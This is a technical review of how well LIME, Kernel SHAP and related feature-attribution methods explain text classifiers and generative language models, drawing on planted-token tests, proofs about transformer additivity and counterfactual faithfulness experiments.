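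Competition from the review's own words is a less likely cause. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with rules that always contradicted the text's original label, so that few ordinary words supported the prediction, and got very similar results.

Gradient norm is clearly the best method for BERT, with an average precision of 0.98, but its average for the LSTM is only 0.61. LIME averages 0.83 for BERT and 0.85 for the LSTM. For the context rule on Toxicity, LIME with deletion has a precision of 0.59 for BERT and 0.96 for the LSTM, so its failure there depends on the model as well as the rule. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are unreliable.

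### Kernel SHAP on planted rules

Bastings and colleagues did not test Kernel SHAP. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared it with LIME and leave-one-out on six decision models of 0.4 to 9 billion parameters. Decision models are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Delaunay put the rule in the question, so the models needed no extra training. In one case, the model was asked to classify a medical note as "immediate" if it mentioned the code word "saffron". The note described a minor sunburn but contained that word. Delaunay applied the three methods only to cases in which the model had followed the rule. All three deleted words, and Kernel SHAP used up to 512 coalitions.

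| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two code words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

The numbers in the table are precision scores, and where the table gives a range, Delaunay reports that range for several methods together. The methods differ only when the note contains more code words than the rule needs. If either of two words is enough to satisfy the rule, deleting one changes the model's output very little, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, while the Shapley value gives each about half of the total effect.

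LIME gives most weight to texts with few words removed, and most of these still contain a code word. This explains why LIME does worse than Kernel SHAP, but perhaps not the size of the gap. If a model followed the rule perfectly, LIME with default settings would give each of three code words in a long note a score of roughly 0.17, about half the Shapley value of 0.33 but still well above the score of an unrelated word. The kernel width or sampling noise may account for the rest of the gap.

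When a rule requires both code words, LIME does far better in Delaunay's test than on the two-token rules of Bastings and colleagues. Delaunay's code words always point to the same answer, whereas the context token in the earlier study occurs with both labels. This fits the explanation that LIME misses tokens because of the sign of their scores, although the two studies also differ in their models and texts.

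The evidence for Kernel SHAP is still limited. Delaunay explained only six cases per rule and model. Its advantage over LIME on the either-or rules is statistically significant but is based on 27 distinct cases.

### Planted tokens and natural evidence

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) object in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that tests with invented tokens cover only extreme cases. They instead inserted actors' names into film reviews and trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the reviews' sentiment. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Of the training reviews, 0.3% contained a planted name.

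The names strongly affected predictions but did not determine all of them. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, the "positive" actor lowered it from 70% to 33%. With rarer names that matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by just 4 points. Because the effect varied, it allows a stricter test than a rule that always holds. A faithful score for a name should rise and fall with the name's influence.

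Although the objection limits what a good result proves, a bad result is still evidence against a method. If a method cannot find the one token that decides a label, there is little reason to trust it on a review whose evidence is spread over many words. On SST-2, gradient × input ranks that token first in only 29% of sentences. LIME does so in 98%, but this result is much less informative because LIME's precision drops as soon as the rule involves a second token. Sarpong and Commey value planted-token tests because the tests provide a controlled ground truth about the model, which human highlights cannot.

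In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used ordinary words instead of planted ones. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, such as "She touches the heart of her aunt" and "He touches the heart of his uncle", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. The versions differ only in the altered words, so only those words can reveal the label. When they altered all gendered words, the trained models reached about 99% accuracy or more, so those models must have relied heavily on the altered words.

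Wilming and colleagues scored each method by the share of its total attribution that fell on the altered words. LIME, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP did best. Kernel SHAP was not among the leaders, but the comparison was unequal because they ran every method at its default settings in the Captum library, which were 5,000 samples for LIME and only 25 for Kernel SHAP. Sentences had up to 30 tokens, so Kernel SHAP often had about one sample per token.

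The correct attribution is also less certain in this test. BERT might give some weight to "kitchen" because of stereotypes in its earlier training. An attribution that accurately reflected this would score worse, since "kitchen" is unrelated to the label in this dataset. Wilming and colleagues accept this because they want to measure whether an attribution highlights words associated with the label, not whether it is faithful to the model.

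### Two tests that rank LIME and SHAP differently

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, used whole sentences as the known evidence in a test called a pointing game. They mixed sentences from human-written and ChatGPT-written answers into hybrid documents and had detectors classify each document as human or machine. When a detector labels a document "machine", an attribution counts as a hit if its top token comes from a machine-written sentence.

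LIME used 500 or 1,000 samples. The SHAP results come from Partition SHAP, so they do not apply to Kernel SHAP. The table gives the share of hits for two detectors based on RoBERTa and for DetectGPT, which uses a language model without training it for detection.

| Detector | Random scores | LIME | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 0.484 | 0.402 | 0.631 |
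| DetectGPT | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| Average | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.692 |

On average, the small difference between LIME and random scores was not significant (p = 0.143). SHAP's lead over LIME comes from the two RoBERTa detectors, as the two methods are almost level on DetectGPT. Partition SHAP may also have an advantage in this game because it scores neighbouring tokens in groups and the correct answers are whole sentences.

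The pointing game assumes that a detector's prediction depends on sentences of the type it predicts. That is reasonable for the RoBERTa detectors, which classified 99% and 92% of ordinary documents correctly, but less so for DetectGPT, which classified 74% correctly. Even an accurate detector may classify a document as machine-written partly because of a human-written sentence, and a method that correctly pointed to that sentence would get no credit.

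Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a removal test on documents that the detectors had classified correctly. Over the first few tokens removed, accuracy fell slightly faster with LIME's ranking than with SHAP's, the reverse of the pointing game result. After ten tokens, accuracy had fallen further with SHAP's ranking (50.4 points) than with LIME's (46.9 points). But removing ten random tokens lowered accuracy by 51.2 points, so neither ranking was better than chance at that stage.

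The pointing game checks only the top token, which counts as a hit if it falls anywhere in a sentence of the right type. The removal test instead depends on the combined effect of several tokens and on how gaps in the text affect the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues note that missing words may themselves help a detector tell human from machine text. They also found that replacing words at random made documents look more human-written. Such damage could overturn a "machine" verdict whichever tokens were missing, which would explain why random removal did so well.

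Delaunay's results show a similar reversal, this time between LIME and Kernel SHAP. On 100 entailment pairs and medical notes without planted rules, LIME scored slightly higher than Kernel SHAP on comprehensiveness, although it was far behind on the either-or rules. Someone who ran only this removal test would have no reason to expect LIME to miss code words that decide the answer.

Schoenegger and colleagues also asked 36 people to predict the detectors' decisions before and after seeing explanations. The share of correct predictions fell from 74% to 64% with LIME (p = 0.006) and did not change significantly with Partition SHAP (76% to 78%). Participants still rated LIME's explanations the most useful.

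## Whether one score per word can describe a transformer

LIME and Kernel SHAP both describe a model by adding up word scores. If a model's outputs don't behave like a sum, using more samples or better ways of removing words cannot make that description exact. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer cannot represent such a sum, except in trivial cases. They conclude that the common attribution methods cannot accurately predict how transformers respond to changes in a text. The proof is short and sound, but it concerns a wider set of texts than LIME and Kernel SHAP use.

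### Why attention averages instead of adding

An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on the token's position $i$, and outputs

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i),$$

where $F$ is the log-odds of the positive class. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 everywhere and $b = 0$, one copy gives 1.5, two give 3.0 and three give 4.5.

A transformer layer instead computes $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is a value vector derived from token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on that token. The attention weights always add up to 1. For a text of $k$ copies of "perfect", this has the following consequences:

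1. All copies have the same embedding, so they have the same value vector $v$ and the same attention score.
2. Equal attention scores give each copy a weight of $1/k$.
3. The attention output is $k \times \frac{1}{k} v = v$, whatever $k$ is.
4. The rest of the layer receives the same input for every $k$, so its output is the same too.

Every later layer also starts from $k$ identical vectors, so the same argument applies. It holds with multiple attention heads and for both encoders and decoder-only models. The transformer therefore gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same log-odds, while the additive model's log-odds for them differ by 1.5. On at least one of the two texts, the transformer must differ from the additive model by at least 0.75. The proof covers all additive functions except constants and functions of the first token alone.

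Leemann and colleagues illustrate this with the rounded outputs of a four-layer BERT. The table compares these outputs with an additive model fitted to the first four texts and with the average of the two words' separate log-odds.

| Text | BERT | Additive model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
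| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

To fit "perfect perfect", the additive model must give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. Adding "perfect" after "worst" then doesn't change the model's prediction, which is off by 2.6.

### What the proof assumes

The proof leaves out position embeddings, which encode each token's place in the text. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, had already proved more generally that, without position embeddings, a transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the different tokens, not on their number or order. They noted that position information radically changes what a transformer can compute. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that marking just the last position is enough to let the output depend on more than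 these proportions.

Leemann and colleagues respond that position embeddings make little difference in practice. They argue that the network would have to undo the normalisation of the attention weights for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. This argument is weaker than the proof, because turning an average into a sum only requires multiplying it by the length. The number of texts would matter if the network had to memorise an unrelated answer for each one. For a related counting task, Yehudai and colleagues describe a solution in which the network's width grows in proportion to the text's length, so long texts require a wide network, but the growth is far from exponential.

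The proof also requires texts that consist entirely of one token, but BERT adds a classification token to every input. If all tokens have equal attention scores, the classification token receives 1/2 of the attention beside one copy of "perfect", 1/3 beside two and 1/4 beside three. The attention output therefore depends on the number of copies, and later steps could recover that number. Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, found that a small transformer trained without position embeddings similarly counted the ones in a marked region by splitting attention between them and a fixed token at the start of the sequence. The best models reached almost 100% accuracy.

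The case against additivity in real transformers therefore rests on experiments. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with position embeddings, on random texts of about 15 words whose true log-odds were exactly additive. On runs of the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant, while those of a simple fully connected network followed the sum of the words' contributions. But only one in twenty training words was "perfect", so a run of ten would almost never have occurred.

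On random texts like those in training, a weighted sum came much closer to the transformers' log-odds, with a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the model and the number of layers. The true log-odds have a variance of 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the weighted sum leaves only 4 to 9% of their variation unexplained.

Leemann and colleagues also explained the runs of "perfect" with Kernel SHAP. Compared with the true weight of 1.5, the scores were too high for short runs and too low for long ones. Shapley values should follow this pattern if the model's output hardly changes with the length of the run. If the output is 2.5 for a run of any length and 0 for an empty text, a single copy scores 2.5 and five copies score 0.5 each. The scores describe the model correctly, but the model has not learned the additive rule.

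### What remains when all the texts come from one input

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a sum to the coalitions of a single input, so they don't need a model to be additive on every possible text. Leemann and colleagues do not analyse the single-input case separately, but one can work out from their formulas which part of the argument still applies.

The repetition argument applies only if a word occurs more than once. In a review without repeated words, no two coalitions consist of one word repeated a different number of times. If the words' value vectors are different enough, each coalition has its own average, and a large enough network could turn every average into the right sum. The theorem therefore does not rule out an exact additive explanation of one prediction.

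Averaging can still cause interactions between words. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are an average of word values, weighted by attention. In the text "great dull film", the values are +3 for "great", −3 for "dull" and 0 for "film", and "great" receives four times as much attention as each of the other words. The table gives the output when the missing words are deleted and when a mask token replaces them, where the mask token has a value of 0 and receives as much attention as "film".

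| Words kept | Others deleted | Others masked |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| dull | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| great, dull | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| great, film | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| dull, film | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| great, dull, film | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With deletion, no single score can describe the effect of the neutral word "film". It weakens the effect of the word beside it, so it lowers the log-odds from 3.0 to 2.4 beside "great" but raises them from −3.0 to −1.5 beside "dull".

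Masking removes this problem by keeping the number of tokens fixed, so "film" has no effect on the output of any coalition. But the words still share attention, so the effect of one can depend on which others are present. Unmasking "dull" lowers the output by 1.0 when "great" is masked and by only 0.5 when "great" is present. A plain sum of word scores cannot represent this joint effect, though a second-order fit could. If all tokens received equal attention, a sum would match the masked outputs exactly, with scores of +1 for "great", −1 for "dull" and 0 for "film".

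The competition matters less in long texts. One word among 200 usually receives a small share of the attention, so removing it hardly changes the weights of the others. An additive explanation should therefore work best when a few words are removed from a long review, and worst when only one or two words remain. In a real transformer, later layers can reduce these interactions or add new ones.

### Two scores for each word

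Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that has the form of a weighted average. They call it SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$ and an importance $s(t_i)$, and predicts

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

SLALOM gives each token a value and an importance. The value is the log-odds that the token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much weight this value gets beside other tokens. Adding the same constant to every importance doesn't change the predicted log-odds, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances.

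If a classifier follows this formula exactly, both scores can be calculated from its outputs on a few very short texts. In the example with deletion, "great" alone gives 3.0 and "dull" alone gives −3.0, so these are their values. Together they give 1.8, which is 80% of the way from −3.0 to 3.0, so "great" has 80% of the weight and its importance exceeds that of "dull" by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. A text of $n$ distinct words needs $2n - 1$ model runs. Because this calculation is numerically unstable, Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to larger samples instead. Of its two versions, SLALOM-eff uses random pairs of tokens from the text, and SLALOM-fidel uses versions of the text with up to five tokens removed.

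They prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM, but the reverse is not true. SLALOM's output is a weighted average of the words' values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. It therefore cannot reproduce the negation example "not good", where the phrase was more negative than either word alone. SLALOM also gives every copy of a word the same two scores, although a transformer may treat the copies differently.

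Leemann and colleagues rank tokens by combining the two scores into one, $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$. They derive this score from the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, but the exact slope of the output with respect to that presence is $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F)$, where $F$ is the output for the full text. The combined score omits $F$, so it is accurate only when $F$ is close to zero. In the example, where $F$ is 1.5, "film" has a combined score of zero, but its exact slope is −0.25 because it takes weight away from the positive tokens.

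### Predicting effects and ranking words

Leemann and colleagues' main experiments use IMDB reviews and two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The versions of these models that they trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews have 31 to 124 million parameters. To measure how well explanations predict the size of an effect, they removed up to ten random tokens and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the predicted change is the sum of the removed tokens' scores.

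SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the model's internals. The remaining methods had similar errors, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that these methods may be as accurate as a sum of token scores can be.

The comparison doesn't establish that one score per word is too few, because the methods are also fitted to different texts. SLALOM-fidel is fitted to texts with up to five tokens missing, which resemble those in the test. Standard LIME and Kernel SHAP are also fitted to much shorter texts, which may make them less accurate on small removals, according to Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem. Fitting a plain sum of single token scores to SLALOM-fidel's samples would show how much of the improvement comes from the second score.

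Leemann and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests, with 5,000 samples for each surrogate method. The insertion test adds tokens in order of their scores, and a lower result is better. The deletion test removes them in the same order, and a higher result is better. One caption mislabels the insertion results as deletion, but the text and appendix label them correctly. The SHAP results appear to come from Kernel SHAP, the baseline named in the paper. The table gives SLALOM-fidel's results for the combined score.

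| Model (IMDB) | Insertion, LIME | Insertion, SHAP | Insertion, SLALOM-fidel | Deletion, LIME | Deletion, SHAP | Deletion, SLALOM-fidel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.901 |
| DistilBERT | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.854 |
| GPT-2 | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.479 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Average | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.731 | 0.868 | 0.866 |

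SHAP ties with SLALOM-fidel for the best average on insertion and is slightly ahead on deletion, although its scores predicted the size of effects much less accurately. Both tests use only how the scores rank the tokens. Multiplying all of SHAP's scores by ten would not change its test results, but it would make every predicted effect ten times as large. A method can therefore rank words well without accurately predicting how much removing them matters.

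The results on Yelp restaurant reviews show the same pattern. SLALOM-fidel, the version designed to predict effects, averaged 0.687 on deletion, compared with 0.854 for SHAP and 0.801 for SLALOM-eff. A developer has little reason to prefer SLALOM-fidel over Kernel SHAP for listing influential words, but more reason to use it for predicting how far a small edit will move the log-odds.

LIME is about as good as SHAP on BERT but much worse on GPT-2. GPT-2's lower accuracy on IMDB probably does not explain the difference. It classified 74% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, against 90% for BERT, but on Yelp both models reached 88%, and LIME still scored 0.444 on deletion for GPT-2, compared with 0.849 for SHAP. Both methods used the same number of samples, so having too few samples cannot alone explain the gap either. Leemann and colleagues do not identify the cause.

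SLALOM is also faster to compute. With 5,000 samples, explaining one text took 11.6 seconds with SHAP, 3.9 with LIME, 3.8 with SLALOM-fidel and 2.0 with SLALOM-eff, which runs the model on only two tokens at a time.

### What LIME's score contains for a simple attention model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived a formula for LIME's scores on a classifier with one attention layer. The classifier has position embeddings and $K$ attention heads, and its output is a linear function of what the heads compute. LIME removes a word by replacing it with an unknown-word token, so the length stays fixed. With a wide kernel and unlimited samples, the score of word $j$ at position $t$ is approximately

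$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} W^{(i)} \bigl(\alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \alpha_{h,t}^{(i)} v_{h,t}^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight from the classification token to position $t$, $v_t$ is the value vector at that position, and $W$ converts that vector into a contribution to the output. The subscript $h$ marks the value a quantity would have if every position held the unknown-word token.

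The score multiplies attention by value, so it reflects the value vectors, which attention weights alone leave out. If the model attends strongly to a word but its final layer maps the word's value vector to zero, the first term is zero. The score also depends on the replacement token, so a word scores close to zero if it contributes about as much as the unknown-word token would, even when that contribution is large.

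However, a single score cannot separate a word's value from the attention it receives. A word with a high value that receives little attention can have the same score as a word with a low value that receives a lot. Masking the second word would free more attention for the rest of the text, but the equal scores would not show this difference.

Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with five default LIME runs on a negative review of 99 tokens, 71 of them distinct, and described the match as very good. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the vectors of LIME scores and predicted scores was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the scores were.

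The constant 3/2 also looks doubtful when all tokens always receive equal attention. In that case, replacing a word changes the output by the same amount whichever other words are missing. A regression with enough samples would return exactly that amount, but the formula gives 1.5 times as much. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change LIME's ranking, but it would distort effect sizes predicted from the formula.

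The theorem assumes that all words are distinct and that the text fills a shrinking share of the model's maximum length, with padding in the rest. The padding receives most of the attention, so replacing one word hardly changes the weights of the others. This makes the classifier nearly additive, which is the easiest case for LIME. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors may accumulate in models with several layers.

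### When scores cannot reveal how a model behaves nearby

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, and this limit does not depend on attention. Completeness is the efficiency axiom with the model's output for the empty text replaced by its average output on a set of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

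Suppose two loan models depend only on income. Both give an applicant a 0.7 probability of approval, and both give 0.5 at the baseline income. A complete method must give income a score of +0.2 for both models. But near the applicant's income, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls. The applicant cannot work out from the score whether earning more would help, because the score depends only on the difference from the baseline output.

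The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case rates of recognising the first and the second behaviour. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than a coin toss. This is a guarantee about the worst case over all models in a class, so it does not mean that SHAP performs at chance on every trained model.

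Three conditions must hold. The feature must vary continuously around its current value, or at least take more than a few values. Some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of models must be flexible enough to behave differently inside the neighbourhood and outside it, as neural networks are.

A word is either present or absent, so word removal does not meet the theorem's first condition. The theorem doesn't directly cover Kernel SHAP on text, but Kernel SHAP has a similar ambiguity there. The table gives invented outputs of three models for a two-word text.

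| Words kept | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| second only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each word has a Shapley value of 0.4 in all three models, but deleting one word from the full text lowers the output by 0.4 in model A, 0 in model B and 0.8 in model C. A user cannot tell which of these will happen from the Shapley values alone, even if they are exact.

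Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. They examined whether the scores could be used to tell if a feature raises or lowers the output, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on images. This version of LIME added random noise to numerical features, so its results do not apply to LIME for text.

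They propose instead to define the question precisely and answer it by running the model directly. In one example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, that a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. Some questions about text take far fewer runs. Measuring the effect of deleting each word on its own takes one run per word, plus one for the full text.

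## Generative language models with billions of parameters

The classifiers in earlier sections were mostly encoder models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, fine-tuned for one task. A generative model can do the same tasks by following a written instruction. For example, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) asked four models to classify a review "as either A (positive) or B (negative)" and to reply with only the letter. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the value function is usually the probability or logit of the label token, here "A". LIME and Kernel SHAP then work as before, but with a prompt, this value can change for additional reasons.

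### How a prompt changes what the scores measure

A label's probability can fall even if the model's preference between the labels stays the same. Suppose a model gives "A" (positive) a probability of 0.80 and "B" (negative) 0.10 for a full review. When LIME removes several words, the model becomes likely to ask for the complete review or refuse to answer, so "A" falls to 0.16 and "B" to 0.02. The drop of 0.64 makes the removed words look decisive for "positive", although "A" is still eight times as likely as "B". Explaining the log-odds between the two labels avoids this problem, because the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed.

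The input also includes the instruction, so the user has to decide which tokens the method may remove. If it removes "(positive)", the prompt no longer defines the letter "A", and the output may change for a reason unrelated to the review. Keeping the instruction fixed prevents this. The empty coalition is then the instruction with no review, and the model may still assign a higher probability to one letter. If the probability of "A" is 0.70 with no review and 0.90 with the full review, the Shapley values of the review's words add up to only 0.20.

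Basu and Chakraborty correct for this initial preference when they test explanations. If $s$ is the model's score for its prediction, $x$ the full text, $x^r$ the text with only the top tokens intact and $\emptyset$ the empty text, they compute

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}.$$

In one example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 for only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words therefore raise the score by 0.22, which is 79% of the 0.28 increase from the full text.

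Words that only mark the layout of a prompt can also affect a model's answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the launch took place. The reply contained the right year but was garbled. When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer. A method that can remove only words in the passage would miss this influence.

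For models that write out their reasoning before answering, one must also choose whether to keep that reasoning fixed when removing words from the question. If it is fixed, the answer may hardly change because the reasoning already contains it. Having the model write new reasoning for every coalition takes far more computation. In a small test by Basu and Chakraborty with 50 maths problems, a DeepSeek reasoning model of 7 billion parameters had a necessity score of 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for whole reasoning steps, so the size of the units can reverse the conclusion.

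Each model run also takes longer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports that a SHAP-based method for comparing a model's answers with its explanations takes more than four minutes per example. At that speed, the 85,000 answers in the study would have taken about 236 days of continuous computation, so the study used LIME instead.

### A test on Gemma that edits the top-ranked words

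Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested Kernel SHAP on Gemma-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used one version fine-tuned on each dataset and one instruction-tuned version that received only a prompt. Their test doesn't leave gaps in the text. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the words that an attribution method ranks highest:

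1. Mask the top 10% of tokens.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
3. Check whether Gemma's prediction changes.
4. If it doesn't, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method counts as more faithful if the prediction changes after fewer edits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used 200 texts per dataset and three editors with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged across the three editors, so lower is better. Texts whose prediction never changes count as 50%.

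| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG News | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
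| Kernel SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, Kernel SHAP did no better than random scores on any dataset. For SST-2, the editors changed 67.8% of predictions when they rewrote the tokens that gradient norm ranked highest, and 53.5% with erasure, which zeroes out one token at a time. They changed 20.7% with Kernel SHAP and 21.5% with random scores.

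On the instruction-tuned model, Kernel SHAP was slightly better than random scores on the two sentiment datasets. The editors changed 25.2% of SST-2 predictions with Kernel SHAP and 20.8% with random scores. On IMDB, they changed 43.2% and 38.7%. With 200 texts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. No method clearly beat random scores on AG News.

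Kernel SHAP's poor results may come from sampling error, which erasure does not have. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran Kernel SHAP with the Captum library but do not state the number of samples. If they kept the default of 25 that Wilming and colleagues reported for the same library, an SST-2 sentence had only about one sample per token.

They also rescaled the scores in a way that can change the ranking. To explain why Gemma preferred one label over the runner-up, they computed Kernel SHAP scores for each label, scaled each set to a length of 1 and subtracted the runner-up's scores from the predicted label's. Suppose one word adds 3 to the predicted label's logit and 1 to the runner-up's, while a second word adds 1 to the predicted label's and nothing to the runner-up's. Plain subtraction gives +2 and +1, which are the Shapley values of the difference between the logits. After rescaling, the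 scores are −0.05 and +0.32, so the less important word ranks first. Integrated Gradients was the only other method they rescaled, and it also did no better than random on the fine-tuned model. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well Kernel SHAP works with unscaled scores and a larger sample.

The editors did keep the texts natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh classed an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. When the editors changed the tokens that Kernel SHAP ranked highest in SST-2 sentences, 2 to 6% of the edited texts were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model. Deleting those tokens raised the share to 81%, and replacing them with a mask token raised it to 98%. But when the deleted tokens were the ones that gradient norm ranked highest, the share was only 20%. In a deletion test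 on this model, some methods would therefore be judged on much stranger texts than others.

For the fine-tuned model, almost no altered texts crossed the threshold, whichever operator produced them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. It's also possible that the fine-tuned model's likelihoods no longer distinguish normal from damaged text, in which case the low percentages don't show that the inputs were familiar.

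The editor's words, like other fillers, can add their own meaning. For example, if the editor is allowed to replace only "a" in "a good film", it could produce "no good film", and the prediction could change even though the model had not relied on "a".

### Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples on four models

Wei and colleagues used a larger and clearly stated number of samples for Kernel SHAP, 1,000 per text. They explained the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four tasks: IMDB reviews, hotel reviews, DBPedia entries with four topics, and consumer complaints about four financial products. They ran the comparison to evaluate their own method, ProtoSurE, which trains a separate model to imitate the language model's answers by matching each sentence to typical examples. The table gives the reported averages over all models and tasks.

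| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share of predictions changed by removing the top sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.134 |
| Occlusion | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| ProtoSurE | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.187 |

Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients have nearly equal comprehensiveness scores. The sixteen individual values for Kernel SHAP average 0.148, not 0.153, and this discrepancy is larger than the gap between Kernel SHAP and occlusion. Kernel SHAP is further behind on sufficiency.

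Wei and colleagues tested whole sentences rather than individual words, averaging the token scores within each sentence and then removing or keeping entire sentences. Averaging can hide a sentence's total contribution. A five-token sentence whose scores add up to 0.20 averages 0.04, while a twenty-token sentence whose scores add up to 0.60 averages 0.03. The short sentence therefore ranks higher, although the long one contributes three times as much. Wei and colleagues also tried sums and maximums but found that averages gave the most reasonable results. ProtoSurE scores sentences directly, which may explain part of its lead.

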